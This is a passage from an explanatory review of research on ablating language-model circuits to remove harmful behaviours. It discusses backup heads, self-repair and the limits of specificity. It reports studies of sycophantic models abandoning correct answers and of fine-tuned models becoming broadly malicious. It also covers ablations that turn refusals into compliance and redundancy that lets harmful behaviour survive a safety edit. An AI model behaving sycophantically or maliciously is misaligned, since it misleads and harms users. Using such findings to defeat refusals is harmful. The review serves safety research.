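Ablating a set of components can disrupt a behavior more than ablating any of the random controls does, simply because the model needs those components for everything. In the same way, pulling out a computer's power cable will stop it from displaying insults more reliably than pulling out a random cable. Li and Subramani tested for this possibility by comparing circuits with one another.

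They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They searched for each task's circuit with EAP-IG and relevance patching, and used the matched random controls mentioned earlier.

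They then measured how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, and subtracted the average loss on that task when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 50 points on average, the difference, called the specificity gap, would be 10 points. They repeated everything with circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

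| Parts of the circuit | Discovery method | Extra loss compared with random parts (share of intact accuracy) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The first row is the most troubling for the safety argument. Those circuits were far more important than random components, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on it hardly more than ablating the circuit for an unrelated task. A researcher who had run only the random control would have concluded that they had found a circuit specific to addition, when the model also uses most of it for science questions.

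MLP blocks explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, a typical EAP-IG circuit included more than 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, so ablating it understandably damaged everything. Too few MLP blocks remained outside the circuit for a properly matched random control, so the controls for those two models were probably too mild, but the other three models gave similar results.

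Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself. But ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. In the median case, only about 4 per cent of the neurons important for one prompt belonged to the task's shared circuit, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the shared neurons for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Sparse-autoencoder features, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons. A developer may therefore have to choose between a stable circuit that isn't specific to the task and a specific one that misses much of what happens on any given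 prompt.

The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23 per cent for heads and MLP blocks, and 16 per cent for neurons. Two teams could therefore ablate mostly different parts of a model and each report that it had found the circuit for addition.

These results do not prove that harmful behaviours are equally hard to isolate. All six tasks have short answers, while insults and deception can extend over many sentences, and larger models may have the capacity for more specialised circuits. Li and Subramani add that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in the activations. They also suggest that overlap may be a strength of the models, because reusing general operations could help them handle new tasks. If so, the discovery methods would be less at fault, but the developer still could not remove the circuit without harming other abilities.

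For the insulting model, the specificity score in the previous section measured how much ablating the three heads damaged other abilities, and it damaged arithmetic and grammar only slightly. The gap used by Li and Subramani compares how much ablating the three heads reduces the insults with how much ablating other circuits does. Suppose ablating the arithmetic circuit lowers the insult rate from 80 to 20 per cent, and ablating the grammar circuit lowers it to 16 per cent. The average drop is 62 points, compared with 68 for the three heads, so the gap is only 6 points. The insults then depend almost as much on each of these circuits as on the three heads, which the specificity score would not have revealed.

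Control tasks can also be too unlike the targeted behaviour to reveal what an ablation damages. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in the small model Qwen3.5-2B. When a user challenged a correct answer, the model abandoned it on 11 of 30 questions. Ablating 20 neurons reduced this to zero. But ablating ten neurons from the same circuit stopped the model from correcting false claims in users' questions, which it had previously done in 103 of 200 cases. Liu and colleagues think the neurons make the model doubt what has just been said, which leads it to correct users' mistakes but also to abandon its own correct answers. Tests of arithmetic and grammar might have missed the loss. Developers who ablate the neurons behind a model's insults should likewise check whether it can still recognise abuse in messages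 that a moderator shows it.

### Absence across a stated range of inputs

The ablated model still insults users on 12 per cent of prompts, so the ablation has not removed the behaviour. Suppose the developers ablate two more heads and then see no insults in responses to 500 new test prompts. Whether this shows that the behaviour is gone depends first on how they count insults.

Liu and colleagues identified 50 neurons, out of 350,208, that seemed to control refusal in Qwen3-4B. They scored refusal at the first token of the answer, as the average logit of openings such as "Sorry" minus the average logit of openings such as "Sure". This was a reasonable shortcut because, in intact models from three families, the sign of the score correctly predicted refusal or compliance for 94 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts. Ablating the 50 neurons lowered the score by 64 per cent, while ablating 50 random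 neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 per cent.

They then classified the full answers to 520 harmful requests. The ablation had changed the format of 80 per cent of the answers, but only three complied, and all three included disclaimers. In 57 per cent of cases, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The neurons controlled the wording of the refusal much more than the decision to refuse. Someone who counted only stock refusals would have concluded that the ablation had made the model dangerous.

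A smaller test gave a very different result. On the prompts that Liu and colleagues had used to find the neurons, the same ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. The difference may come from the prompts or from how they judged the answers, since this test allowed the model only 60 tokens. Either way, researchers who report how an ablation affected refusal need to state exactly what counted as refusing.

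In the invented example, scoring replies against a list of rude words would lead to the opposite mistake. The ablated model might stop calling users idiots and start telling them they had done well for someone of their ability. The count of rude words would fall to zero even though the replies were still contemptuous.

A score based only on the final answer can miss changes too. When Xu ablated one set of heads in the model OLMoE 1B-7B, accuracy on IOI hardly changed, but the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. Conversely, if an ablation moves a polite reply just ahead of an insulting one, the model will be polite whenever it picks its most likely reply, but rude again when a user's phrasing or randomness in word choice favors the insult. The developers should therefore report how probable insults remain, as well as how many they saw.

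A claim that a behaviour is absent also has to specify the inputs it covers. "No insults in response to single English messages of up to 200 words" can be investigated, and it excludes long conversations and other languages. Behaviour can vary even among prompts that seem alike. After Liu and colleagues ablated the 50 refusal neurons, 7 of 17 answers to prompts about suicide changed from unclear to refusals, the opposite of the general trend. Results also do not transfer easily to other models. Xu studied four tasks in three models, and no two of the twelve task-model combinations had both the same main type of attention head and a similar effect. A developer who releases a new version would have to repeat the work.

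A finite sample leaves some uncertainty within the stated range. Liu and colleagues calculate that finding no sycophantic answers to 30 questions is still compatible with a true rate of up to 10 per cent.

Joshi and colleagues attribute a more pragmatic view to Nanda and colleagues, in which interpretability researchers should choose test tasks that bring them closer to their ultimate goal and judge a method by its results on those tasks. On this view, if the insults stop, it may not matter whether anyone has correctly explained why. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds elsewhere. They cite edits to models that stopped working when users rephrased a question, and classifiers that failed on new kinds of data. The pragmatic approach is reasonable for inputs that developers can sample. But they can't sample attacks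 that nobody has invented yet, so they need some reason to expect the ablation to hold against them, and an explanation of why it works could provide one.

### Loss of the capability

After an ablation, a model may stop insulting people in normal use but still be able to. To test for this, the developers could ask it to write dialogue for a cruel character, show it several insults and ask for another, or switch languages. They could also train it briefly on insulting text. If 20 examples bring the insults back, while a similar model that never learned to insult people needs 5,000, most of the capability survived the ablation. If none of these attempts produces insults, that is evidence that the capability is gone, but its strength depends on how thorough the attempts were.

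In one exchange from the sycophancy experiment, an ablation changed how the model's answer began but left its knowledge intact. Liu and colleagues suggested to Qwen3.5-2B that the capital of France was London. The intact model disagreed. After they ablated ten neurons, the model began by agreeing, then pointed out that London is in the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris.

### Necessity, sufficiency and safety

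Necessity and sufficiency scores support separate claims, and neither claim follows from the other. Suppose the invented model has two groups of heads, and each can produce insults by itself. Each group is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the model can still produce insults when one group is ablated. Suppose instead that one head finds something about the user to mock and another puts the mockery into words. Ablating either head stops the insults, so both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone.

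A model can contain several circuits that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so finding one does not show how many others exist. When Yu and colleagues ablated every MLP neuron outside their Llama refusal circuit, the model refused all the harmful requests in the test, compared with 48 per cent for the intact model. They repeated the search and found other circuits that could also produce refusal alone. These shared on average only 26 per cent of their parts.

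Sufficiency is also the wrong test for someone trying to remove a behaviour, because it concerns what the circuit can do alone, and the danger comes from what the rest of the model can do without it. A necessity test measures that, but only on the tested prompts and only with the remaining components in the state the ablation left them. Those components may compensate for the loss, as the next section discusses. Barez and colleagues consider strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve, because many behaviours have redundant pathways and components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases. Someone trying to defeat the ablation would look for those cases.

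Even with perfect scores on both, the developers would know only about insults, not about other harms the model might do. A companion app for teenagers also has to meet a different standard from a tool for screenwriters, who may need characters to insult each other. To call the model safe, the developers would have to decide which harms matter where it will be used and gather evidence about each.

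## Can a backup mechanism restore the behaviour?

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever an internal score exceeds 1. Component A adds 3 to the score. Component B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2.5 when A is missing. No other component affects the score.

| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Score | Harmful answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
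| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Ablating one component at a time gives an effect of 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Both numbers are misleading. A produces the whole score in the intact model, yet it appears to account for only a sixth of it. B appears to do nothing, although it restores most of the score when A is ablated. The two effects add up to 0.5, but ablating both components lowers the score by 3. The other 2.5 comes from the interaction between A and B, so neither individual effect includes it.

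Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Here the developers can easily notice it, because the harmful answers continue after they ablate A. Suppose instead that B can take over only in long conversations, and the developers test the ablation only on single messages. The score falls to 0 in every test, so they conclude that the behaviour is gone, but it returns once a user talks to the model for long enough.

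Hidden redundancy is more dangerous because the ablation looks successful. It is also harder to study, because researchers usually discover a backup when a behaviour survives an ablation. Most of the evidence therefore concerns redundancy that is visible immediately after the ablation.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-known case is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI task and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Three of them, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the team ablated all three at once, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5 per cent, which surprised them. They repeated their search in the ablated model and found eight other heads that had compensated for the loss.

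In the intact model, four of these eight backup heads closely resembled the original name movers. Of the others, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. A team looking for backups by their resemblance to the originals could have missed half of them.

Unlike B in the example, the backups were already partly active before the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the backups' combined direct contribution to the right name's lead at 0.57 logits before the three name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards. The lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

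The discovery showed Wang and colleagues that a circuit can perform a task alone and still leave out part of the machinery. They therefore proposed a test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M the whole model and F the average score on the task, then for every set K of components in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike when they lose the same parts. A circuit containing only A would match the intact model perfectly, with a score of 3 for both. Without A, however, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 2.5, and the gap exposes the missing backup.

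The 26-head circuit did well in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups, such as the name movers. A search for the worst sets exposed much larger gaps between the circuit and the full model, the largest equal to 87 per cent of the model's original score. A developer who used the 26 heads as a list of everything to ablate would therefore have an incomplete list, even though this was an unusually thorough study of a small model. Ordinary users can't remove attention heads, so the result is not an attack on the model.

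*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such arrangements as OR gates, in which either of two paths is enough to produce the output, and finds that they typically link backup paths for the same function. Activation patching can miss them. If an experimenter puts corrupted values into one path during a clean run, the other path still produces the output, so neither seems necessary. Putting clean values into a corrupted run works better when both paths are normally active, since either one restores the output. It would still miss B, because B adds nothing on a clean prompt and its clean values would therefore restore nothing.

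### How much does the rest of the model compensate?

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

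McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared a direct effect with a total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's favoured answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers, but in most layers it was smaller.

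Part of the compensation came from another attention layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the favoured answer's score. They lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising it.

At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Whether that preserves a behaviour depends on how far the original score exceeded the threshold for it. If the ablation would have removed a score of 3, restoring 70 per cent leaves 2.1, which is enough for a threshold of 1 but not for one of 2.5. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important a component is, the more likely the model is to withstand its removal. A small drop after an ablation is therefore poor evidence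 that the component did little.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect would hold for smaller ablations and ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using The Pile, a large collection of training text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

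If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda thought a process this noisy was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

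Part of the self-repair came from a rescaling step that the earlier formula for the residual stream left out. Before making its prediction, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. If the size falls from 10 to 9, every other contribution grows by about 11 per cent. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step may account for 30 per cent of self-repair, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

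The size of this effect depends on the replacement values. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M shrank the residual stream on all of the 2 per cent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, while resampling shrank it on 91 per cent of those tokens. A researcher explaining the intact model can reasonably treat this kind of repair as a side effect of the experiment, but a developer who has permanently edited the weights can't, because the same rescaling happens every time the edited model runs.

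A small number of neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head also contributed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons that compensated varied between prompts. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16 per cent of tokens.

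These results are somewhat reassuring for people who want to map circuits, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a reduced effect is often enough to identify an important component. But someone making a safety claim also needs to know about components like B, whose effect in the intact model is zero. If repair varies so much between prompts, a team that sees none in its tests can't assume there will be none on other prompts.

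Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation of why self-repair exists. On their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and many layers each correct errors that remain in it. If one head fails to copy a name, a later head can copy it because it is still missing. This fits their observation that the so-called backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nobody has ablated anything. It fits less well with the fact that other heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired. If harmful behaviours work the same way, the next component able to produce the behaviour would do so once the first was removed.

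### Is the backup already at work?

In the opening example, B switches on when A disappears. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like a switch is a steady opposing force that was already there. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a response that starts suddenly from one that changes gradually.

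To tell these possibilities apart, they gave pairs of statements, one true and one false, to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They adjusted these neurons in steps between their normal value and the value they take for the opposite statement, and measured how later parts of the model responded. Most responses changed along a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on would do nothing new until the signal was weak enough, and then jump. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked.

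Self-repair includes both counterweights and backups, and the difference would affect how one interprets a failed ablation. Suppose component A adds 5 to the harmful score, and a counterweight that responds only to A subtracts 2. Ablating A removes both effects, so the score falls from 3 to 0. The behaviour stops, although the measured effect of 3 understates A's contribution of 5. Of the two, only a true backup is enough by itself to keep the behaviour going after A is ablated.

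Ahmad and colleagues also found the pattern in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. Most of their evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and they chose directions whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsity. Their results show that some compensation already happens in the intact model, but they don't rule out dormant backups.

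Parts of a model may commonly oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. Much of the work on backups uses GPT-2, so findings from that work may not predict well how newer models respond to an ablation.

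### Searching after the main component has gone

The obvious way to find backups is to ablate components in combination. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and an experimenter would have to run each combination on every test prompt. Larger sets may also be needed. In the IOI case, the three name movers and eight backups form a set of 11 heads, and there are more than 9 quadrillion ways to choose 11 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads.

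Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a circuit that someone has already found. Their algorithm, conditional co-ablation, goes through the remaining components one by one:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known circuit.
3. Ablate the candidate as well, and measure how much the output changes from step 2.
4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

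For a known circuit S and a candidate u, the score is

growth(u) = E(u, with S already ablated) − E(u, in the intact model),

where E is the size of the change. They calculate E from the logits of all possible next tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considered likely, so the method doesn't need to be told the right answer. In the opening example, using the harmful score for simplicity, B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 2.5 once A has gone. Its growth is 2.5. A useless component has an effect of 0 both times, so its growth is 0.

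Subtracting the first effect excludes components that matter equally whether or not A is present. For example, a component that keeps the whole model from producing gibberish would have equally large effects in steps 1 and 3, so its growth would be close to zero.

With about 1,000 candidates, the search takes about 2,000 runs per prompt. Gong and colleagues prove that this comparison captures every interaction between the candidate and the circuit, including those that involve several of the circuit's components at once. They also prove that no method can find some backups without it. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no per-component score calculated from those values can distinguish the two.

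In a test on the eight documented IOI backups, the method ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The new method was less accurate at the top of its ranking, where it scored 0.557 out of 1 on a measure that penalises false alarms. The same intact-model method scored 0.098.

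To check that the eight top-ranked heads carried out the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held those eight heads at their original values so that they couldn't respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with large variation. Adding the top eight to the incomplete circuit also reduced its gap from 0.47 to 0.24 in a version of the completeness test.

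The search depends heavily on its starting point. Gong and colleagues started it instead from 16 other sets of three heads, each about as damaging to remove as the three name movers. The method then ranked backups above other heads only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Developers who start from the wrong circuit will probably miss the backups.

Results outside the documented circuit were weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, heads with more growth tended to contribute more to repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models from six architecture families, completing a circuit with the heads the method chose worked better than completing it with random heads. The method did better than a tougher comparison, the next most likely heads of the same type, in only five of the eight models.

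A single search can also miss backups that have backups. Suppose a third component, C, adds 2.5 only when both A and B are missing. After the developers ablate A, ablating B has no effect because C takes over, and ablating C has no effect because B is still working. Both have zero growth, although the harmful answers continue. The developers would have to ablate combinations again with A already ablated.

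The method can still miss hidden redundancy because it measures growth only on particular prompts. If B takes over only in long conversations, a search that uses single messages will not find it. Developers can reduce this risk by searching on many kinds of input, including some they did not use to find the original circuit.

### Is there one responsible circuit?

Searching for backups assumes that there is a main circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single circuit, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each performed the task perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

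None of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one such interpretation. Part of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Networks trained on more tasks at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, so a language model, which has to learn many tasks, might also have fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

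Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The circuits from 20 searches used 7,382 different connections, more than a fifth of the model's total, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

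Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backups that become active only after an ablation, because they believe the alternatives are already active in normal operation. Their main test is weaker evidence for that, since it shows what a circuit can do when the rest of the model is switched off. When they removed only one circuit, whichever it was, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, close to guessing. So the second circuit could do the task alone, but it did not restore the model's accuracy when the first was removed. The 96 connections the circuits share may have been essential to both, or other parts of the model may have interfered. Either way, most of the second circuit was still there, which could matter if someone trained the model further.

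Another of their experiments closely resembles the example of A and B. They identified three connections that could perform the task fairly well by themselves, then cut them in the otherwise intact model. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to between 31.3 and 31.6 per cent. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

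Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using prompts made of common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on the others. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They concluded that the search had found interchangeable versions of the same computation. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this conclusion, because the 11 connections common to their 20 circuits achieved over 90 per cent accuracy on their own.

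Researchers can also mistake several mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average their scores over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. If a model insults some users by one mechanism and others by another, the average may hide the difference, and the procedure doesn't check for it.

The phrase "the responsible circuit" is therefore ambiguous. In the opening example, it could mean A, which produces the harmful answers in the intact model. It could mean A and B together, since developers must ablate both to stop the harmful answers. Or it could mean either circuit, since each can produce the answers without the other. McGrath and colleagues raise the same question about the Hydra effect, and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help answer it.

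Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Developers who want to remove a behaviour can accept this. They don't need to know which circuit produces the behaviour, but their ablation has to break every circuit that could. Ablating a connection shared by several circuits may break several at once. They can report only that ablating certain components stopped the behaviour on certain prompts, and that a search for backups on those prompts found none. Calling those components "the responsible circuit" would imply that the developers had ruled out other circuits.

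## What happened when harmful behaviours were ablated?

Most of the experiments described so far ablated harmless skills, such as copying a name. Researchers have also tried to disable toxic language, broad malice and unwanted knowledge. These attempts usually reduced the harm, sometimes by more than 90 per cent, but much of what had disappeared tended to return when researchers trained the model further.

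An attempt to ablate a harmful behaviour can succeed through removal, where the model loses whatever it needed to produce the behaviour, or through suppression, where it keeps the mechanism or knowledge but something stops that from affecting the output. Someone who has forgotten a phone number and someone who has promised to keep it secret will both fail to give it when asked, so asking can't distinguish them.

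### Toxic text in GPT-2

To choose the 12 connections they cut in GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues put a switch on every connection and adjusted the switches to minimise

loss on web text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · penalty for ablating many connections,

where α and λ set the importance of the second and third terms. A classifier then scored the toxicity of each version's replies to toxic prompts from 0 to 1. In the table, the worst prompts are those that drew a score above 0.9 from the original model.

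| Version | Toxicity of replies | Toxicity on worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on web text | Loss on web text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

The 12 cuts, made with zero ablation, lowered average toxicity by 28 per cent and barely affected the model's performance on ordinary text. The 84 cuts, made with mean ablation, did somewhat better. Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) almost eliminated toxic replies, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed something toxic. A model needs that skill to summarise an abusive message, for example.

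The losses on toxic text make it hard to say that either ablation removed the behaviour. Li and colleagues had defined removal by a rise in that loss, but cutting 12 connections hardly raised it and cutting 84 slightly lowered it. The ablated models wrote less toxic text but could predict toxic text about as well as before, which looks more like suppression. Li and colleagues did not retrain the ablated models to see whether the toxicity returned, or cut the same number of random connections for comparison.

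The same method gave a cleaner result on a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. Cutting 400 of its 38,000 connections lowered accuracy on the digit 3 from nearly perfect to 21 per cent, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on other digits fell only from 99 to 97 per cent.

### A persona behind broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand examples of insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also appears after training on other kinds of bad advice. It suits ablation research because it is easy to provoke and researchers still have the model from before the harmful training.

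In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 that had strengthened most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them, though the researchers allowed up to 10 per cent of answers to become incoherent.

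Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rate of misaligned answers.

Steering away from a feature can reduce a behaviour more than ablating the feature does. Suppose the persona feature adds 2 to a harmful score and other parts of the model add 3. Ablating the feature leaves a score of 3, but steering hard enough against it can bring the score to 0. Steering can therefore show that pushing against a feature counteracts the behaviour, without showing that the behaviour depended on that feature.

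Ablations of persona directions have had smaller effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that ablating a model's own persona direction reduced misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 per cent, while a random ablation left the rate near 22 per cent. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, projected a small set of persona directions out of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as it generated answers. This removed 36 per cent of the misalignment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 52 per cent. Either the rest reached the output by other routes or the projection was too weak to stop it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

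It is also unclear how widely a single direction applies. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. But in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ablating a direction associated with a different kind of harmful training did not remove the behaviour.

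To find the attention heads involved, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction, then replaced the outputs of the top five with those the original model would have produced. The table shows the percentage of answers that another AI model judged misaligned.

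| Harmful training | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets drawn from the same layers, which is a better control than most studies in this area have. The answers did not become less coherent, and three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and between 11 and 23 per cent of answers were still misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir did not search for other heads that might explain the rest. The method also requires running the original model alongside the misaligned one, so a developer able to use it could use the original model instead.

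One feature may not account for every harm called "misalignment". When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, it recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. A feature for sarcasm could cause such errors. A developer who ablated the toxic persona and tested only for illegal advice could therefore miss a separate mechanism for false answers.

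Ordinary retraining reversed the misalignment more completely than these ablations did. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment rate fell to 0.1 per cent. When they used correct health advice instead, the rate fell to 0.5 per cent, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code. The team suggested that retraining on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour without undoing the effects of the insecure-code training.

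Such quick recoveries may be weak evidence of what has changed inside the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training responses largely explained why a few good examples also seemed to realign its models almost at once. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A model that switches so easily in both directions has probably not lost the ability to misbehave.

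### Stopping misalignment before it forms

Intervening during the harmful fine-tuning worked much better than intervening afterwards. Nadaf found the persona directions by having the original Qwen model read identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recording how the activations differed. Projecting these directions out at every step of fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent.

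The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.90 to 0. This result leaves open whether the projection blocked broad misalignment or the model's ability to represent any bad character, an ability that a novelist using the model might want it to keep.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, managed to keep most of the narrow behaviour. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and identified 20 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 20. Steering with these features could make the original model misaligned and repair a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model to minimise

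task loss + λ · Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²,

averaged over the training text, where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model under training and zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original. The penalty applies only when a feature grows beyond its original strength. For features that weaken as misalignment develops, the subtraction runs the other way.

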